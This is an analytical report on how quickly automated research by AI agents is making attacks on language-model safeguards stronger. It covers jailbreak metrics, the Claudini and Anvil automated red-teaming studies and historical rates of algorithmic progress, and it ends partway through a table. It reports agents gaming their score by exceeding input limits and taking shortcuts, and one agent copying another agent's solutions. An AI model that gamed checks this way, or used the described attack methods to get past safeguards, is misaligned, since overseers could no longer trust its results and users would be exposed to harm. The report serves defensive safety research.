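# Forecasting how fast automated research will strengthen attacks on AI safeguards

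## What would a forecast of attack strength predict?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large collections of text and can answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks with other software. A model that helps a chemist or a network administrator can also help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, so developers add safeguards to stop models from giving harmful help or obeying hostile instructions. Researchers, hobbyists and malicious users look for ways around these safeguards. Until recently, people did this work by hand or wrote programs to do it. AI agents, which are models that plan and act over many steps, now do part of this research, inventing and testing attacks with little human help.

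Developers choose a model's safeguards before release and attacks come afterwards, so it matters in practice how fast automated research will strengthen those attacks. A forecast first has to define "stronger". Attacks can become more reliable, become cheaper, or arrive sooner, and improving in one of these ways does not necessarily mean improving in the others.

### Safeguards and the ways past them

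Refusal training rewards the model for declining harmful requests, which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Developers also train models on known attacks, which requires specific examples of failure, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Developers therefore usually learn to block an attack only after somebody has found it.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that screen its conversations as they happen. An input classifier checks the user's message, and an output classifier checks the reply before the user receives it. A reply can look innocent on its own but harmful beside the message that prompted it, so the developer Anthropic now has its classifiers judge the two together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a check that uses very little computing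 covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. This system adds about 1% to the computing required, down from 23.7% for the first version.

Classifiers also block some harmless requests, and the developer decides how many such mistakes to accept. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block many requests that were probably benign, reasoning that a wide safety margin leaves less chance of missing a harmful one (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A developer could defeat every attack by refusing every request, so any figure for a safeguard's strength needs to be reported with the share of ordinary requests it blocks.

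Account monitoring is slower. The operator looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations and bans the users responsible. A ban can't undo the answers an attacker has already received, but it limits how often they can try. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists account monitoring alongside refusal training and real-time monitoring.

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a user past these safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for one request and fail for the next. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and it worries developers more because a serious project, such as making a weapon, takes many questions. Researchers test for universality in different ways, so the same procedure could pass one study's test and fail another's. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the nonprofit FAR.AI,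 counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses eight target requests and counts an answer as a success if an automatic grader gives it at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer's intentions, from prompt injections, in which a third party works against the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for the user, and the model may then leak private data or delete files.

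An attacker's options also depend on access. Someone who holds the weights has white-box access, which means they can observe the model's internal states and calculate how each small change to the input would change the output. Someone with black-box access can only send messages and read replies, sometimes with the model's probabilities attached. Attackers who hold the weights often need no jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute finds that basic techniques cheaply remove trained-in refusals and that anyone running the model can switch off its external monitors. White-box research still matters for closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, because attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one, and no operator can ban them while they practise.

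### Three quantities

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of targets on which an attack succeeds within a stated budget. For example, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half of the time when they have 10 attempts. A success rate means little without the budget. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the budgets of two attacks reversed their ranking. According to the same study, researchers should also state whether a rate counts single responses or requests with at least one successful response, because the two can differ greatly. The set of targets also varies between studies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests, while *Constitutional Classifiers++*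 used eight. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is better, rest on comparing results measured in such different ways.

Cost to break instead fixes the result, say one universal jailbreak, and measures the expert hours, queries or computing an attacker needs to reach it. Timm and colleagues estimated this cost in dollars, using an automated random search over combinations of known techniques, and got $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same search, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. These estimates depend on the search method as well as the safeguard. When experts chose the combinations, 500 candidates yielded 385 universal jailbreaks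 for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 from 1,000 random candidates. FAR.AI therefore calls its leaderboard a floor in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and adds that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it.

An attack that rarely succeeds can still cost less per success than one that succeeds often, as an invented example shows. Suppose that attack A succeeds on 2% of tries and costs ten cents per try, while attack B succeeds on 30% of tries and costs $60 in computing per try. On a benchmark that allows one try per request, A scores 2% and B scores 30%, so A looks much weaker. But if the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of success per try. An attacker with $60 can make one try with B, for a 30% chance of success, or 600 tries with A, for a near-certain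 success. The average cost per success is the cost of a try divided by *p*, which is $5 for A and $200 for B.

This result depends heavily on the tries being independent. If A always succeeds on the same 2% of requests and never on the others, 600 tries are no better than one. An operator that bans accounts after a few blocked messages would also raise the real price of A's tries well above ten cents. A single-try success rate would be the same in all these cases, so *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends reporting results across a range of budgets.

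The remaining quantity is the calendar time from a safeguard's release to the first successful attack of a given kind. It depends on how much work the safeguard takes to break and how much effort attackers put in. If a safeguard takes 400 expert hours to break (another invented figure), ten people who each spend ten hours a week on it will need about four weeks. A hundred people working full time, or agents that do the same amount of work, will need half a working day. Cheap automated labour can therefore shorten a safeguard's life even if attack methods don't improve.

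Attackers' effort is hard to observe, even for the operator. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug bounty that invited outsiders to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had the participants' usage logs and surveyed them about their hours, but could only estimate the total as 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody has such logs for attackers at large, so forecasts of calendar time are more uncertain than forecasts of cost.

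The measures also don't convert neatly into one another. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. For the next version, it reports that 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts produced one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Both results indicate strong safeguards, but a reader can't use them to work out how much stronger the second version is.

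All three quantities also leave out harm. Some jailbreaks damage the model's abilities. In Anthropic's tests, certain techniques cut a model's score on a set of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. The draft scale that Anthropic proposed in July 2026 for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks therefore starts with what the attacker gains beyond existing tools. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, however reliably it works. The next factors are how many kinds of task the jailbreak opens up, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

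### Frozen and maintained safeguards

The question of how fast attacks improve could mean either of two things. It could mean how much easier a frozen safeguard, which nobody changes after release, becomes to break as attack methods advance. It could also mean how the contest between attackers and defenders develops when both improve.

The answers can trend in opposite directions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that research halves the cost of breaking any given safeguard each year, and that each year's new safeguard costs three times as much to break as the previous year's does at that point. If today's newest safeguard costs $1,000 to break, breaking that same safeguard will cost $500 in a year and $250 in two. Breaking whichever safeguard is newest at the time will cost $1,500 in a year and $2,250 in two. An observer who tests only the newest safeguard each year would see costs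 rise 50% a year and might conclude that attack research had stalled.

Much of the published evidence has this form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* plots the success rate of prompt injection within 10 attempts for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, each tested shortly after its release. The rate falls over time, which is good news for defenders, but it doesn't show how fast attacks improved, because the defences changed from model to model. To isolate the attacks' progress, researchers would have to keep an old model unchanged and test each year's best attacks on it.

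A forecast also needs a careful starting point, because published tests can understate how strong existing attacks are. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original tests, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They used existing general techniques, tuned them to each defence and ran them with large budgets. The original tests had relied on fixed lists of old attacks or on weak automated ones. A forecaster who treated the jump from near zero to 90% as a measure of how fast new attacks are invented would badly overestimate that speed, since most of the strength was already available to anyone willing to put in the effort.

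When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the safeguards stay frozen for people who decline to install later repairs. The operator of a closed model can change its safeguards for every user at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way past the safeguards, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. By 30 June the company had trained a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests.

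That figure applies to one technique, which Anthropic judged minor. The company adds that complete robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible. For a safeguard maintained this way, how often new attacks appear and how long each repair takes (the remediation time) matter more than the first successful attack. Attackers also respond to repairs. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, reports that over two years the team answered each advance in defence with a more sophisticated attack.

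### Autoresearch

The new element in this contest is autoresearch, a loop in which an AI agent proposes, programs and tests new methods against a score. The name comes from a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026 to improve the training of a small language model. VentureBeat reported that the agent completed 126 experiments in one night, each running for about five minutes on one graphics processor, and kept only the changes that improved the score.

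*Claudini* (2026), a study in which such a loop produced stronger attacks than any of the 30 or more existing methods it started from, sets out four steps:

1. The agent reads the existing methods and their results.
2. It proposes a new variant and programs it.
3. It submits the variant for a test under a fixed computing budget.
4. It inspects the result and starts again.

The fixed budget keeps the comparison fair, because a method cannot win merely by running longer.

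Attack research suits this loop unusually well because an attack on a language model is scored automatically within minutes or hours, whereas a medical experiment may take months and its result may need interpretation. The agent can try to raise the score by what *Claudini* calls "hill-climbing", keeping whatever changes help and building on them. Defence is harder to score this way because a good safeguard has to stop attacks that nobody has tried yet and still let ordinary users through.

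The score is also the method's weak point, because an agent can raise it without improving the attack. In one *Claudini* run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began exceeding the permitted input length and searching for lucky random starting points. Its reported score improved a great deal, but its results on test cases outside the loop did not. The method is also limited by access. The *Claudini* agents had the weights of the models they worked with, so they received a finely graded score after every test. An attacker who can only send messages to a closed model may learn little more than that a classifier blocked the request, and each blocked request gives the operator evidence of the attack. For closed models, how well the loop works under those conditions matters more than how fast it works in the laboratory.

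### From research effort to policy

A forecast useful to a developer or a regulator has to link several stages, and no published forecast yet links them all. Researchers have measured some of the stages separately, so any number for all of them together is an illustrative calculation that combines findings with assumptions.

The chain begins with research effort. Agents can run far more experiments than people, but ten times as many experiments may not produce ten times the progress, especially if most of them adjust existing ideas. Other fields where people have improved algorithms over decades can serve as a reference class, a set of past cases that provides a starting estimate of the rate of progress. The records set in those fields also suggest whether progress comes steadily or in jumps.

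Better methods must then lead to higher success rates, but the two don't rise in proportion. An attack that already succeeds 95% of the time has little room to improve, and one that a classifier stops completely may improve for a long time without its success rate rising. Success rates in turn affect how long a safeguard lasts, which also depends on the number of attackers and how quickly defenders repair the safeguard.

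The last stage is policy. A safeguard that will fail one day can still be worth using if it lasts long enough. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when a dangerous capability becomes known and when it becomes cheaply available to people who would misuse it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. A developer who expects a safeguard to last three months needs a different release plan from one who expects three years, especially if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because published weights can't be recalled.

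## What has automated research already done for attacks?

In controlled tests, AI agents have produced attacks that beat the best published ones, and in one developer's trials they outperformed paid human testers in far less time. How much these results represent progress in attack research depends on what the agents started with, how much computing power they had, and what the researchers counted as success.

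AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, provides an earlier baseline. It tests whether agents can break 75 defences without human help. The defences are meant to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. *Claudini* reports that the best agents succeeded against 21% of the real-world defences and 75% of the tidier ones written in the style of capture-the-flag contests, which are practice puzzles for security specialists.

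The benchmark is also less demanding than research, because each attack only has to work against one defence. A new attack method is much more useful if it works on requests and models its inventor never tried it on.

### Agents that write attack programs

*Claudini*, which first appeared in March 2026 and has since been revised, studies one family of attacks. Each attack is a program that searches for a short string of text that, when added to a message, makes a model likely to produce an output the attacker has chosen. The program needs the model's weights to guide its search. An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments, rewrote the search program rather than writing attack strings itself. It received 33 published programs of this kind and their results, to build on and outperform.

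The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that OpenAI published for screening messages against a written policy. The agent developed its programs on a single harmful request, with a budget of 10^15 arithmetic operations. The researchers then ran the programs on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 300 times as much computing for each attack, which one modern data-centre graphics processor can do in about ten minutes. The agent's best programs from two separate runs of 100 experiments each got 75% and 80% of the requests past the safeguard, compared with 47.5% for the best published program.

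These rates correspond to 19, 30 and 32 successes out of 40 requests, so chance alone could move any of them by about a dozen percentage points. For each run, *Claudini* reports the program that did best on these same 40 requests, and the best of 100 candidates probably scored well partly by luck. But the best of 33 published programs has a similar advantage, and the two runs came within five points of each other even though neither had access to the other's work and they ended with very different programs. The agent's lead is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

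The published programs did better than the agent's on the practice request, which they fitted almost perfectly, but worse on the new ones. Anyone who compared the methods only on the practice request would have chosen the worse one.

The March version of the study reported lower figures for the same safeguard model: 40% for the agent's best program and at most 10% for published ones. Between the two versions, the agent's lead shrank from a factor of four to less than two, while the gap in percentage points hardly changed. More computing per attack can shrink the lead this way because it lets weak programs succeed on more of the easier requests. We therefore can't assume that a lead measured at one computing budget will be the same at another.

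The second experiment used no harmful content. The agent had to write programs that forced small open models to output strings of random text, which is a pure search problem. It attacked three models in turn, and the researchers moved it to the next one when progress stalled, after 19 experiments and again after 63.

They then tried the best programs on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. On 50 test cases, the agent's best program made the model obey the hidden instruction every time, compared with 82% for the best published program. On a smaller version of the model, with a tenth of the compute, programs by two agents succeeded 84% and 92% of the time. None of the agents had practised on either version or on prompt injection. Research on small, freely available models can therefore produce attacks that work against a hardened one, as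 long as the attacker has the hardened model's weights when running the attack.

In this second comparison, the researchers had tuned the published programs with Optuna, a standard tool that tries different values for a program's settings and uses the results to choose the next ones, but can't change how the program works. Optuna ran 100 trials on each of the 25 best programs. The study compares the two approaches by their loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the chosen output. A lower loss is better, and zero would mean the model was certain to produce that output. The agent beat Optuna's best result by its sixth experiment and reached a loss ten times lower by its 82nd version. Its improvements also held up on new targets, while Optuna's mostly didn't.

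The results for the safeguard model include no tuned versions of the published programs. Adjusting a few of their settings might therefore have closed some of the gap between 47.5% and 80%. *Claudini* concludes that existing attacks have a lot of unused potential, and recommends that researchers compare new attacks with tuned versions of old ones.

### Recombination and new ideas

Most of the agents' progress came from combining parts of published methods and then adjusting the settings. The best program from the random-text experiment began as a merger of two of the agent's earlier variants, both built from published parts. The agent then made 46 versions that differed only in their settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stalled search improving again.

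The researchers tested how much the agents relied on earlier human work by giving them one well-known program instead of all 33. With one program, the best loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 1.06 to 6.03 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents given one program could still find earlier work on the internet. Claude found another published method there and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of the program it had.

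This could mean that automated research will improve attacks quickly at first and then more slowly. Published methods had accumulated for years without anyone systematically combining them, and an agent can test combinations quickly. After that, it would need new methods to combine, invented by people or by the agent itself. There are many combinations to test, however, since 33 methods make 528 pairs and 5,456 groups of three. Most of these would be useless, but a run of 100 experiments can cover only a small fraction of them.

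*Claudini* gives a reason to expect more from agents than they have shown so far. Its agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher can notice something odd in a half-finished experiment and follow it up. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that this set-up held back new ideas more than any limit of the models did, and they treat their results as a lower bound. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, independently arrived at the same central idea, which the researchers think may be a local optimum, meaning it is better than similar solutions but not necessarily the best overall. Developers have since released stronger models, which is another reason to treat the results as a lower bound.

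The agents' attempts to game the score also make the results harder to interpret. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that gave a very low loss on the random-text task without improving the search. The shortcut also did well on held-out targets, because they were more random text of the same kind. It fell behind the tuned published programs only when the researchers tried it on prompt injection. Held-out tests therefore catch such false progress only if they differ enough from the practice task.

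In another run, GPT-5.5 found that a Claude agent was using the same processors, looked at that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. The research loop can run without people, but in these experiments people still had to decide which results counted.

### Agents against closed models

An attacker who can only send messages can't use the programs that *Claudini* produced. The best evidence about closed models comes from Anvil, a system that Anthropic built to test its own safeguards. Anvil runs many sessions of Claude in parallel. Each session sends requests to a protected model, reads the replies and changes its approach. Researchers can also give it starting strategies. Because Claude carries out the attack itself instead of writing a program to do it, Anvil is better evidence of how easily AI can apply attack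 ideas than of how fast it can invent new methods.

Anthropic first compared the automated system with people on questions about biological weapons. People had attacked its classifiers in bug bounties between April and September 2026, and the system then worked on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the system found a better jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier generation and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. Anthropic had aimed to reach this point by January 2027 and did so in early October.

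In one biology bounty, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on Anthropic's description of its Anvil system. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three more. Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average after the same number of requests, so the number of requests doesn't fully explain its advantage. Its three universal jailbreaks also scored better than the two best human candidates, both on average and in the worst case. Anthropic built the system, set the target and judged the results, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate how easily its own safeguards fail.

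In cybersecurity, the protected model had to carry out whole tasks in a simulated environment, such as exploiting an old flaw in a web browser. Before the direct comparison, people had already found this hard during Anthropic's search for weaknesses. In one exercise, two outside expert teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

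The direct comparison used six tasks and four model set-ups, again making 24 combinations. The experts attempted 22 and reported success in 11. Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to reach its first success in each. Anthropic accepted only two of the experts' 11 successes, because in the other nine they had used a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Excluding those nine makes sense when testing one model's safeguards, but a criminal could also use a second model. All 11 successes may therefore be more relevant for estimating real danger, and counting them narrows Anvil's lead considerably.

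The safeguards still made these attacks harder. For most tasks, Anvil needed between 100 and 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold, and the hardest set of tasks took about 2,800 messages each on average. An automated attacker can send that many without tiring, but the same increase could turn an afternoon's work into weeks for a person typing each message.

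The third area was information leakage, which here means getting a model to reveal reasoning that its developer keeps hidden. 智东西 reports that human experts took more than 27 hours and about 102,200 requests to find their first serious leak. Anvil found one after 435 requests, about 235 times fewer.

That ratio compares one first success with another, and the number of requests needed for a first success depends heavily on luck. Suppose that each request by the experts had the same small, independent chance of causing a serious leak, and that the same was true of Anvil's requests, though with a possibly different chance. An observed ratio of 235 would then be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true advantage anywhere between about 6 and about 9,000. A more reliable result is that by the time Anvil had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak, it had succeeded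 on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The two sides' worst leaks were about equally severe.

Anthropic also compared the strategies that humans and Anvil had used in biology. Claude sorted samples of the attacks into 54 types, of which 30 appeared in both groups, 18 only in the human attacks and 6 only in Anvil's. Anvil's attempts scored higher on average for 21 of the 30 shared types. The 6 types found only in Anvil's attacks had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 found only in the human attacks.

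Anvil carried out most known strategies better than people did, but people tried a wider variety. The count of attack types depends on which attacks Claude sampled and how it divided them into types, and a bounty with hundreds of participants brings together many different backgrounds. Still, *Claudini* found a similar result under very different conditions. In both cases, the agents were strongest at getting better results from ideas that people already had.

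Anvil also tended to get past the safeguards more often when a stronger version of Claude ran it. Attacks can therefore improve as general-purpose models do, even without new research on attacks.

Better tools also helped. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's previous best system, which lacked tools for probing the classifier's scores. Outsiders normally don't see those scores, so Anvil's results probably overstate what the same model could do from outside the company.

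Anthropic now also uses Anvil to measure its defences, and the results show that testing with a fixed set of old attacks can be misleading. When the company replayed recorded attacks against successive classifiers for hidden reasoning, the share that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. But when Anvil could adapt its attacks, the newer classifiers only roughly tripled the number of requests it needed for half of its sessions to produce a serious leak, from 2,631 to 9,003 on Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1.

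### What counts as a success

An attack can get past a safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous, and the experiments vary in how close they come to obtaining it. In *Claudini*'s test on the safeguard model, an attack succeeds when that model labels a harmful message as safe, but the model it protects could still refuse to answer. In the prompt injection test, an attack succeeds when it makes the model write one harmless word, so the 100% result doesn't show that the same attack could make an agent carry out a long and damaging series of actions.

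Anthropic's tests come closer to measuring harm. Its biology comparison grades the severity of what the model reveals, and its cybersecurity tests require the model to finish a task. But a detailed answer about a weapon may still be wrong, or useless to someone without a laboratory and the skill to use it.

The success rates also leave out what happens after an answer is sent. Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response among its safeguards, alongside real-time classifiers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer method that asks the model to judge the conversation immediately after each of its replies. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, 94% of the high-priority ones, and 1% of harmless conversations.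 These figures can't be read as the share of successful jailbreaks the method would catch, because they measure agreement with another classifier and a jailbreak good enough to fool the first layer of defence might fool this one as well.

Automated attacks give monitors a lot of activity to examine. In more than 84% of its test sessions, Anvil made at least five consecutive attempts to find out what the classifier would allow. If an operator closed every account after 100 suspicious requests, a task that takes 2,800 messages could use up as many as 28 accounts. The attacker would have to pay for those accounts, keep them from being linked, and carry the work from one to the next. A count of messages leaves out these burdens. Requests Anthropic receives from real users suggest that most people trying to extract hidden reasoning are much less capable than Anvil. As the classifiers improved,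 these users' success rate fell from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1 and from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5. Anthropic made other improvements over the same period, so the decline can't all be attributed to the classifiers.

An outsider who wanted to build something like Anvil would also need a model that doesn't refuse to carry out attacks. When Anthropic left the safeguards on for the model that ran Anvil, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of its sessions, most of them at the first request. An outsider could instead use a model with public weights, since its refusals are easy to remove. In *Claudini*, one such model, Kimi K2.6, wrote attack programs about as good as those of Claude Opus 4.6.

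## How fast have algorithms improved in other fields, and what does more research effort buy?

The experiments with attack agents cover less than a year, and each used its own targets and budgets, so they can't be used to estimate a long-run rate of improvement. Other branches of computing have records that go back decades. In the fields that researchers have measured most closely, the time it took for better methods to halve the computing needed for a task ranged from eight months to more than ten years. For about half of the standard problems in computer science textbooks, methods have barely improved.

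People produced nearly all of that progress. Agents add research effort, and economists have a formula for how progress responds to effort. On most estimates, ten times as much effort produces well under ten times as much progress.

### Separating methods from machines

A 2020 program running on a 2020 computer beats a 2000 program running on a 2000 computer partly because the newer computer is faster. To measure only the improvement in methods, researchers fix the task and run both programs on the same machine, or they count arithmetic operations, which don't depend on the machine. The gain is the factor by which the newer method reduces the computing needed for the same result.

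A halving time makes gains from different fields comparable. If the computing needed for a task falls by a factor *g* each year, it halves every ln 2 / ln *g* years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a factor of 2.8, that is 0.693 / 1.03 = 0.67 years, or eight months. When a study gives only a total gain, we first convert it to a yearly factor. A 50-fold gain over 20 years is a yearly factor of 50^(1/20), or about 1.22, which gives a halving time of three and a half years.

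For attacks, the equivalent quantity is the cost of breaking a frozen safeguard. If breaking one takes $1,000 of computing today, in a year it would take about $350 with a halving time of eight months, or about $820 with a halving time of three and a half years. Cheaper computers would lower both figures.

The same progress can look steady on one scale and slow on another. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gives the example of a chess program whose rating rises by a steady amount each time its speed doubles, while the number of positions it examines grows exponentially. Attack success rates are especially misleading because they flatten near 100% even if the attack needs fewer and fewer resources.

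### Solvers, games and textbook algorithms

Grace collected data on logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, industrial planning and machine learning. In these areas, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware did. Chess programs, for example, gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and hardware seems to account for roughly half of that.

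The measured rate depended heavily on who chose the problems and when. Satisfiability, one of the logic problems, asks whether any combination of true and false values makes a formula true. Solvers improved by only 5–15% a year in competitions, where organisers set the problems before anyone knew the results. A researcher who selected problems afterwards to illustrate the field's progress found far larger gains, including one problem whose solving time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996. Grace recommends giving more weight to competitions. Papers on attacks are mostly closer to this researcher's selection than to a competition, because their authors choose the targets and are more likely to publish an attack that works.

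Some of the best data come from industrial planning. Linear programming finds the best plan when every quantity can vary smoothly, such as litres of fuel. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as trucks, which makes the search much harder. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the fastest old and new programs for each problem on the same computer. The new programs were about 9 times faster on linear problems and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones. Hardware became about 20 times faster over the same period.

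These factors leave out the largest change. One collection of 240 mixed-integer problems included 149 that no old solver could finish within a day, even on a modern computer. The new solvers needed 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues reported these problems separately because any combined figure would depend on arbitrary choices. The overall speed-up would be 37-fold with a one-hour time limit, but 8,125-fold with a 24-hour limit and a heavy penalty for unfinished problems.

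Measuring progress in attacks presents the same difficulty. FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, found none, and estimated that finding one that way would cost more than $14,000. If a new method found one for $500, the gain would be at least 28-fold, but its exact size would be unknown. A halving time can therefore describe progress against safeguards that existing attacks already break, but it is little help in predicting when an unbroken safeguard will be broken.

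More computing power would have helped the old solvers only a little. Only 14 problems took them between two hours and a day, so most were either solved within two hours or not solved within a day. Koch and colleagues report that unsolvable problems almost always became solvable because of a better algorithm, and that each new idea now helps a smaller share of problems than earlier ideas did.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives a much faster rate for mixed-integer solvers, with speed doubling every 13 months over 21 years. Its average includes problems that the older solvers failed to finish, which Koch and colleagues left out of their factor of 50. Progress may also have slowed. Koch and colleagues cite one comparison that found a 12-fold gain between 1997 and 2002, and another that continued it to 2012 on different problems and found a 4.7-fold gain.

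Part of the early speed came from old ideas. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a release of a commercial solver that was almost ten times faster than the previous version. Its developers had added cutting planes, which shrink the search by excluding regions with no whole-number solution. A chart of the solver's history labels this jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog", because mathematicians had worked out much of the theory long before anyone put it into the software. The agents in *Claudini* also did best when they could draw on a library of published attacks. A field can make fast gains from a backlog like this, but it can't repeat them once the backlog is used up.

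Satisfiability solvers allow an unusually direct comparison of progress in algorithms and hardware. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested old solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one, using the same 200 problems. Three solvers from 1996 to 2003 each solved 71 to 93 problems on a 2019 machine, while three from 2016 to 2019 each solved 77 to 106 on a 1999 machine. Two decades of better algorithms therefore helped at least as much as two decades of better hardware. On the 2019 machine, the new solvers each solved 188 to 195.

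All these fields attracted attention partly because they were improving. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced this selection bias by starting from 57 textbooks. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each made up of the algorithms for one problem, such as sorting a list, and traced their improvement through more than a thousand research papers. Around half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, because a new method made it feasible to do a calculation that had been impossible in practice.

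The typical rate depends on the size of the problem. The median family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion, which means halving times of about 12, 5 and 3 years. These rates average over long periods without improvement, since the average family had fewer than two improvements after its first algorithm. The share of families that improved in a given decade has also fallen since the 1970s. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had already reached their mathematical limit and that researchers may have found the easier improvements first.

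### Language models

The computing needed to train language models to a given level of performance has fallen faster than in most of these older fields. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the year it was published. They measured improvement in methods by the effect of the year, with size and text held fixed. They found that this computing requirement halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, for a gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

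Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind that number. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computing. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, so some of the gains evidently overlapped.

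Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they compared designs at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less computing than its predecessor to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When they extended this trend to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text produced 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer with a small computing budget would have gained perhaps 20-fold over the same period, which is less than the gain from a decade of hardware improvements.

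The apparently steady progress therefore came largely from a few inventions that became more valuable as budgets grew. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models that use one further improvement. The series appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with the design that came before the transformer, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer, because it is always twice as efficient as one.

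Both effects could distort estimates for attacks. *Claudini* compared agents with published programs and found different leads at different computing budgets, so a halving time needs a stated budget and baseline. Multiplying the gains of separate attack techniques could also overstate their combined effect. If techniques overlapped as much as the improvements to the small language model did, three that each halve the compute an attack needs would together cut it to about a quarter, rather than an eighth.

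The table converts the main measurements into halving times. The figure for image classifiers comes from an earlier study that Ho and colleagues cite.

| Field | Source | Gain from better methods | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold a year | 8 months |
| Language models, rebuilt from known innovations | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold a year | 11 months |
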